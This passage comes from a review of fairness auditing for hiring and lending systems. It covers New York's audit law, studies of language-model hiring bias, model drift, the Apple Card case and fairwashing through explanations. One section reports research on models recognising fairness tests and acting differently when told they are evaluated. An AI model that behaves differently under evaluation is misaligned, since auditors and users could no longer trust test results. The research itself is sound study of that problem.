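
New York requires a specific calculation but gives employers a lot of freedom over the data. The Digital Services Act requires a broader review and leaves the choice of measure to the platform and its auditor.

### Is an imperfect published audit better than none?

Nearly all of this criticism was possible because the audits were published. Gerchick and colleagues could not otherwise have found the random test data. The city took the 32 companies it reviewed from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled by searching for posted audits. More than half of the audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers publish unfavourable figures.

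The law may also affect employers' behaviour before anyone reads an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided automated tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the tools, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

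The main argument against such audits is that they can reassure people without good reason. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no group sizes. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Legal incentives may make this worse, because an employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while one that posts nothing runs little risk.

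These objections support changing the rules more than they support ending publication. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep every version on a public website. Some employers now replace last year's audit at the same web address, so the old results disappear. The city could also require each employer to publish its own counts next to the pooled ones, which would add little work because the employer already has to give those records to the auditor. A register would still miss employers that decide the law does not apply to them, unless they had to file a statement explaining why.

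## Do the results hold when the decision system is a language model?

Most of the theorems described so far assume a fixed classifier that turns a row of data into a yes or a no. A large language model's prompt contains instructions as well as the application, and changing the instructions can change the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models with almost no bias in a simple hiring test became biased when the prompt described a real employer.

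One study took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked each model whom to interview. It tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In the simple version of the experiment, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

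Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

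A company could therefore report truthfully that its model showed no bias in a simple test, even if its recruiters use a prompt that produces a large gap. Reading the model's reasoning would not help an auditor much. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible for the bias, but the bias persisted after they removed it. Their prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and adding them might change the results again. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of bias. Inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit led them to penalise the same groups.

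### What paired name tests make easier

Language models also make some audits much easier. An auditor can write an application, submit it under two names and compare the answers, without needing any of the company's records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of applications for each of 14 models, using real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in all the other pairs, so the gap was:

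(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. These gaps are smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found, even though the prompts named real employers and locations. The two studies used different models and instructions, so it is unclear which difference explains the smaller gaps.

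Pairing makes the test precise because education and experience are identical within each pair. If GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted about half of all candidates, an auditor comparing two groups of unrelated applicants would need roughly nine times as many applications for the same precision. The tests are also cheap. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its test of hiring, lending and medical decisions costs less than ten dollars per model.

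However, a paired test measures how a model responds to a name, not whether it accepts real groups at equal rates. A model that rejected everyone with a career break would treat both names in every pair alike, but it might reject many more women than men. Names also suggest social class, not only race, as Morla and colleagues confirmed when they asked models about the names in their test. The result also covers only the characteristics the auditor varies. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, so a test limited to race and sex would miss the bias against disabled candidates.

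### How the form of the question changes the result

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings. They found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly changed which one it chose, so an employer could treat every name alike and still give an advantage to the candidate whose résumé came first.

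In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), Lukk varied the form of the question, using requests for financial help with medical bills, rent or education. When 14 models rated requests one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored higher than white claimants. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. These effects are small, but their direction for Asian claimants depends on the format, so reporting only one format would be misleading.

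Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, which varied by race, the typical model always divided the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap. Random differences in either direction raise that average, and varied requests leave more room for such differences.

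The pattern does not seem to hold everywhere. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for a similar reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models and 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved ranking by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data are not sufficient to establish that it is really larger.

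Vohra and Ravikiran's study also shows how an accidental choice of cases can distort a result. When they reworded the instructions, the result seemed to turn against Black candidates by 0.32 points, but in that part of the test Black names had appeared on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only 0.01 points.

The result of a chatbot audit can depend on how the user's demographic group is signalled to the model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to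 less favourable ones. Across the study, the type of signal affected the answers more than the race it signalled. An audit that used only names would have found almost no difference between the groups.

### Is there a representative set of prompts?

An auditor of an ordinary classifier can draw people at random from a list of applicants. For a language model, the auditor also has to choose the wording, the format and the surrounding details, and there may be no list to draw these from. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much these choices matter, using 200 stereotyped statements about social groups and eight models. They created 360 versions of the question, varying the task, the tone and the role the model had to play, and treated the average over all of them as the correct score.

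With 200 answers per model, an audit that used a single version was wrong by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points for an audit that drew at random from all the versions. A developer that could choose one version after seeing the results could easily choose a flattering one. In a comparison of four common types of bias test, the type of test changed which model looked more biased for nine of the 28 possible pairs of models.

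The correct score in this study is still an average over questions the researchers wrote, rather than questions sampled from records of real use, and they say the true mix of uses is unknown. This problem is easier to solve for a hiring tool, because the employer or vendor usually fixes the instructions. The auditor can demand those exact instructions and combine them with real job advertisements and applications. A general chatbot has no fixed instructions from its users, so the auditor must either sample real conversations or justify an invented mix. Biswas and colleagues note that audits of language models typically assume a large, representative set of queries.

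### When the same question gets different answers

A language model may accept an applicant on one call and reject the same applicant on the next. Gan and colleagues found that answers changed in 17.1% of cases when they worded the same question five ways. Some of this variation was random. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings, and in 6.3% when the researchers sent an identical question three times, using the setting that should make answers most repeatable.

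Auditors can mistake this variation for bias, as Morla and colleagues report doing in an earlier draft. They found that the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, and read this as a substantial disparity. But the spread of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the spread of two, even if all the groups are treated alike, so chance accounted for nearly all of the ratio. Comparing six groups with six identical runs avoids this mistake.

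Randomness also makes verification cases less useful, because a single contradiction no longer proves that an answer was false. If 6.3% of questions get mixed answers over three calls, two calls disagree about 4.2% of the time. At that rate, an honest company would give a contradictory answer on at least one of 50 verification cases 88% of the time. The auditor therefore has to count the contradictions and check whether there are more than randomness alone would produce.

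### When the model changes after the audit

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same test over 13 months, asking models whether and how much to invest in a startup. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini gave identical prompts to the same date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, and found that the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over white American names in 2025 and none in 2026. No single change was significant under a stricter analysis that allowed for the small number of names, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern.

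The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way. DeepSeek's replacement shows why an old audit can mislead. The earlier model had given founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other founders when it invested in both. With the new model, this difference fell to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. If unfunded founders are counted as receiving nothing, the total advantage more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported a large improvement. Elite education is not a protected characteristic, and favouring it may be justified, but the same thing could happen with race or sex.

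Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, whereas an audit under New York's Local Law 144 can be used for a year. Because a paired test costs little, an employer could repeat it after every update. But the employer has to know about the update, so Facchini proposes that every answer identify the model version that produced it. Repeated tests also need a baseline. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, and an employer who compared results only once a year could have mistaken that rise for a slow trend.

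### Do models recognise fairness tests?

Recent models more often show signs of detecting that they are being tested, and Vohra and Ravikiran measured this for fairness tests. They showed five models their earlier requests and asked what each one was for. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when the applications were identical except for names that signalled race, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality.

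The way the question was asked also affected the answers here. When given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably prompted that answer.

It is less clear whether recognition changes the result. The models in this study ranked identical applications equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. Lukk suggests that models may split money equally because they detect a test, because the prompt resembles bias tests in their training data, or because equal treatment is right when only the names differ. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts mentioning gender made six open models use "they" more and "he" less. Similar small changes to two published benchmarks sometimes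 reversed the direction of the bias. Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that the models detected the test, since patterns in the training data could explain the shift.

*Value Leakage* (2026) reports the most direct experiment, in which telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced their bias towards their own values, a different kind of bias from demographic bias. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Adding the evaluation notice to disguised hiring tests would help to settle whether it affects demographic bias.

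### Which earlier results carry over?

| Earlier result | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gaps, impact ratios, and disparities hidden by subgroups or pooling | Directly | They depend only on recorded decisions, however the system made them |
| Changing a few answers can close a gap | Directly | Each false answer still moves a group's rate by the same amount |
| Random sampling prevents selective disclosure | With a new assumption | The sample must also cover the prompts and model versions in use |
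| Verification cases expose false answers | With a new assumption | The auditor must know how often honest answers vary |
| Nearest-neighbour audits compare similar people | With a new assumption | Someone must define the distance between two texts |
| Well-chosen questions can pin a model down | With a new assumption | The auditor must be able to list every model and prompt the company might use |
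| Tests on whole records can detect a selected sample | Not yet tested | Lafargue and colleagues used tables and photographs, not written applications |
| Fairness visibility can hide a disparity | Not yet tested for chatbots | The evidence comes from yes-or-no decisions about conference papers |

The assumption about listing models is the hardest to meet, because a company can change a language model's decisions by editing a paragraph of instructions. The theoretical limits for very flexible models are therefore a better guide than Yan and Zhang's guarantee. A company could deceive an auditor without training a second model, by using one prompt for the audit and another for its applicants.

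The defence against colluding auditors has been tested on language models, but only on models used as classifiers. Fairness visibility would be harder to apply to open-ended advice. It compares people with the same true outcome, but two users who ask for legal or medical advice may have no such outcome in common, and they seldom see each other's answers.

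## What do affected people conclude from the outcomes, explanations and audits they are shown?

The network models of Masrour and colleagues and of Charpentier assume that people judge their treatment by comparing themselves with those nearby. The best evidence for this assumption comes from research on pay.

### Do people compare themselves with those around them?

In March 2008 the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, put the salaries of state employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, used the site for a field experiment at three University of California campuses. They emailed a random selection of employees about it and surveyed all employees three to ten days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. At UCLA, where the researchers also asked what people had looked up, 87% of the new users had checked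 the pay of colleagues in their own department.

The researchers combined three answers into an index: satisfaction with pay, satisfaction with the job, and whether pay was fair compared with others in the department. Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered this index by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The email prompted only a minority of recipients to visit the site, so the effect on those employees may have been up to 3.6 times larger. Employees who earned more than the median showed no significant change.

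Some UCLA employees got a placebo email that also mentioned pay inequality but linked to a list of top administrators' salaries. This email had no significant effect on low earners, so the dissatisfaction probably came from the information about colleagues' pay rather than the mention of inequality.

These results support the network model's assumptions that people look first at those close to them and that doing worse than others matters to them but doing better does not. The model's sharp cutoff fits less well. It gives a score of 0 to everyone below the average of their comparable neighbours, but in the experiment the reaction came mainly from the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and people just below the median hardly reacted. No single neighbourhood size seems to fit everyone. Staff reacted more strongly to their position in the department than on the whole campus, while for faculty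 the wider comparison may have mattered more.

Only about 20% of employees answered the survey, and it had no question about whether they thought the university discriminated by sex or race. A person can feel underpaid without suspecting discrimination. The network model does not separate these either, because its formula does not include which group the neighbours belong to.

Card and colleagues conclude that employers have a strong incentive to keep pay secret. About a third of US companies had contracts that forbade employees to discuss their pay. Such a contract can make pay look fairer without changing anyone's salary, by keeping employees from comparing salaries.

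### Can people tell how another group fared?

A person has to estimate a rate for each group to suspect group discrimination, and personal networks are a poor source for both rates. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea, who estimated how common attributes such as smoking were among the people they met and in their whole country. The researchers compared the national estimates with official surveys. When people mostly knew others like themselves, those in a minority overestimated its size and those in the majority underestimated it. The errors were larger for smaller minorities.

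The survey cannot establish that the networks caused the errors, since participants reported on their own contacts. Someone who believes that smoking is common may also overcount the smokers they know. Asking their contacts may not help people correct these errors much, since according to *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), people in networks with strong homophily cannot improve their estimates by combining them with those of their neighbours, who have too little new information.

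Neither study asked about acceptance rates, but these would be hard to judge from the outcomes of people one knows. Suppose a system accepts 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and a member of group B knows the outcomes of 15 people from group B and five from group A. Even if these 20 people are a random draw from their groups, group B will have the higher acceptance rate among them about 31% of the time.

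### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then reported a large gap between his own limit and his wife's. Within days Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It ran a regression, a statistical method that can hold other factors constant, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination,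 intentional or otherwise.

The spouses had compared credit limits with the person whose finances seemed most like their own. But spouses who share a bank account can have very different credit histories. In some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, and in others one spouse had several credit cards and the other had one. The complaints were good evidence that limits differed within marriages, and reason enough to investigate, but they could not show that sex was the cause.

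Public complaints are also a selected sample. Suppose 50,000 couples apply to a bank that ignores sex when setting credit limits, and in 1% of them one spouse gets a limit at least ten times the other's. If husbands and wives are equally likely to get the higher limit, 250 wives will have a far lower limit than their husbands. If a few of those wives posted about it, their cases would look like a pattern, and the 250 husbands with far lower limits than their wives would have no reason to join in.

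The regression covered far more people than any couple could see, but it tested something narrower than many readers may have wanted to know. The published report gives no approval rates or average limits by sex, so nobody can calculate a parity gap from it, and it doesn't list the factors the regression held constant. If wives less often have a mortgage in their own name, a rule that gives higher limits to people with mortgages will give wives lower limits on average, but an analysis that compares only people with similar mortgage histories will not count this as a disparity. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate inequality that past discrimination created.

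It also criticised the lack of transparency. The law requires lenders to explain a refusal, but not the size of a credit limit. When the regulator asked, the bank could explain every decision that people had complained about. Until then, the applicants had little information except what their spouses got.

### When the explanation looks fairer than the model

Companies can explain a complex model with a simpler one, such as a short decision tree, that imitates its decisions. The simpler model can look fairer than the one it imitates, and using it to present an unfair model as fair is called fairwashing by explanation.

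Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, studied whether an auditor can detect this. In their scenario, people who suspect unfair treatment give the auditor their records and the decisions they received, and the auditor demands an explanation from the company. Their analysis uses two rates:

- T is the share of the model's acceptances that the explanation also accepts.
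- F is the share of the model's rejections that the explanation wrongly accepts.

If T and F are the same in both groups, then:

explanation's parity gap = model's parity gap × (T − F)

Suppose the model accepts 40 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, and the explanation has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. The explanation then accepts 36 + 6 = 42 people in group A and 27 + 7 = 34 in group B, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. An imperfect explanation of this kind understates the disparity even if it wasn't designed to mislead.

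Shamsabadi and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, claiming that no explanation of an unfair model can avoid this completely, but their proof covers only the case where both groups have the same T and F. If the explanation instead wrongly rejects one person and wrongly accepts another in each group, it still accepts 40 and 30 people, so the gap stays at 0.10.

A theorem in Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, applies to both examples. The explanation's gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, where a wrong acceptance counts as +1 and a wrong rejection as −1. Errors that cancel out within each group therefore don't change the gap.

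To detect deliberate fairwashing, Shamsabadi and colleagues compare how the explanation errs in each group. An honest explanation should match the model about equally well in both groups, while one that hides a disparity has to depart from the model differently in each. The test calculates T and F for each group, along with the matching rates for rejections, and combines the differences between the groups into a single number, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It flags the explanation if this number exceeds a threshold. The auditor can query the explanation but does not need access to the model.

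The result depends heavily on the threshold. One model trained on the COMPAS reoffending data had a parity gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the test could pass by offering an explanation with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap an explanation could have and still pass was 0.107, so the company could still hide half the gap. The test also covers only demographic parity between two groups, and it uses cases from people who complained, who may not be typical.

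Lowering the threshold further would catch more companies, but some of them would be honest, because explanations can be much less accurate for certain groups even when nobody has manipulated them. Balagopalan and colleagues found such gaps when they measured how often explanations agreed with models on four datasets, about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. In the worst case, which involved race in the bar exam data, accuracy for one group was 21 percentage points below the average. Other combinations of model and explanation method showed almost no difference. Training methods designed to protect the worst-served group reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

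Unequal accuracy does not always distort the parity gap. For one neural network trained on the income data, the accuracy of the explanations differed by about 21 points between men and women, but the average errors differed by only 0.8 points. The explanations were therefore unreliable for individuals of one sex but still gave nearly the right parity gap. An auditor who cares about both individual explanations and the parity gap has to report accuracy and average error for each group.

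### Does trust follow fairness?

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that explanations make decisions seem fairer. This effect is desirable only if the decisions are fair. Two recent experiments gave people explanations of unfair models.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people loan recommendations from a model that favoured men. Charts showed how much each factor, including sex, had contributed to a recommendation. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. Trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations when the researchers made the model fairer, but it also rose by 0.19 when they changed only the charts' design to make the same model seem less biased.

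The model in Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions, then made their own. One group saw little more than the candidates and predictions, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and the real results of similar candidates.

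All the added information was accurate, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair, and nobody worked out the full rule. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 43% mentioned a problem with race or sex, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

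The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust. Of four fairness ratings, only the one about race differed significantly between the groups, and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four ratings. The model's accuracy figure of 93.7% is true but misleading, because predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

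The two experiments are compatible because they gave participants different information. The charts in the loan study showed how much sex had contributed to each recommendation. Participants in the bar exam study received plenty of material, but it left out which characteristics the model used, so they could not find the problem in it.

The evidence on trust labels for AI is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that labels raised trust in one study, but concludes that such effects are not universal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. Both papers mention as a possible reason that a label does little to raise trust in a system people already trust.

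A label can also change what people say about a system more than what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot prone to flattery, some after a warning about the flattery. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Labelling it only as AI made no detectable difference. The study was not about fairness, but it is a reason to measure applicants' decisions as well as their opinions.

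A search of research preprints found no study that showed published bias audits to real job applicants and measured what they concluded. The experiments above used paid volunteers with nothing at stake in the decision. It is therefore unknown whether the audits posted under New York's Local Law 144 reassure applicants, worry them or go unread.

### What would a notice have to state?

A reader can judge a claim of fairness only if the notice gives both the result and the choices behind it. The Apple Card report includes some of this information, and is more detailed than most public statements about a lending system.

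| What to state | Why a reader needs it | Apple Card report |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Results for other employers or jobs may not apply to the reader | Nearly 400,000 New York applicants |
| Period | Applicants and decisions change over time | From launch to the first complaints |
| Groups, with counts and rates | An overall verdict can hide a disparity | Women and men, without rates for either |
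| Who drew the sample, and from what | The company may have selected the cases | The bank supplied the data, with no account of how it chose the cases |
| Model version | The system in use may no longer be the one in the audit | Not given |
| Uncertainty | A small sample can show a gap, or hide one, by chance | Not given |

A short notice could cover all six points. For a hiring tool, it might read: "From January to June 2026, version 3.2 of our software screened everyone who applied for our warehouse jobs. It recommended 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 300 of 1,000 women (30%). Another 90 applicants did not state their sex. An outside auditor took the records from the job board that received the applications. We estimate a gap of 6 to 14 percentage points for similar applicants in future. We switched to version 3.3 in July and have not audited it yet."

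The audit covered every applicant, so the gap among these 2,000 people is exactly 10 points. The range still matters to a later applicant, who wants to know how the software treats people in general. With 100 men and 100 women and the same two rates, the range would run from 3 points in favour of women to 23 points in favour of men, so the audit would not show which group the software generally favours.

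If the company adjusted the comparison for qualifications or credit history, the notice should list the adjustments and also give the unadjusted rates. It should leave out impressive details that are irrelevant to fairness, such as the name of the university that developed the model. Correll and colleagues found that such details, even when accurate, can raise trust in a discriminatory system.

It is unclear whether applicants would understand even a good notice, but an employer or regulator could test this cheaply by showing some applicants a notice about a system with a large gap and others a notice in the same format about a system with almost none. If both groups trusted the system equally, the notice would not be helping them judge fairness.
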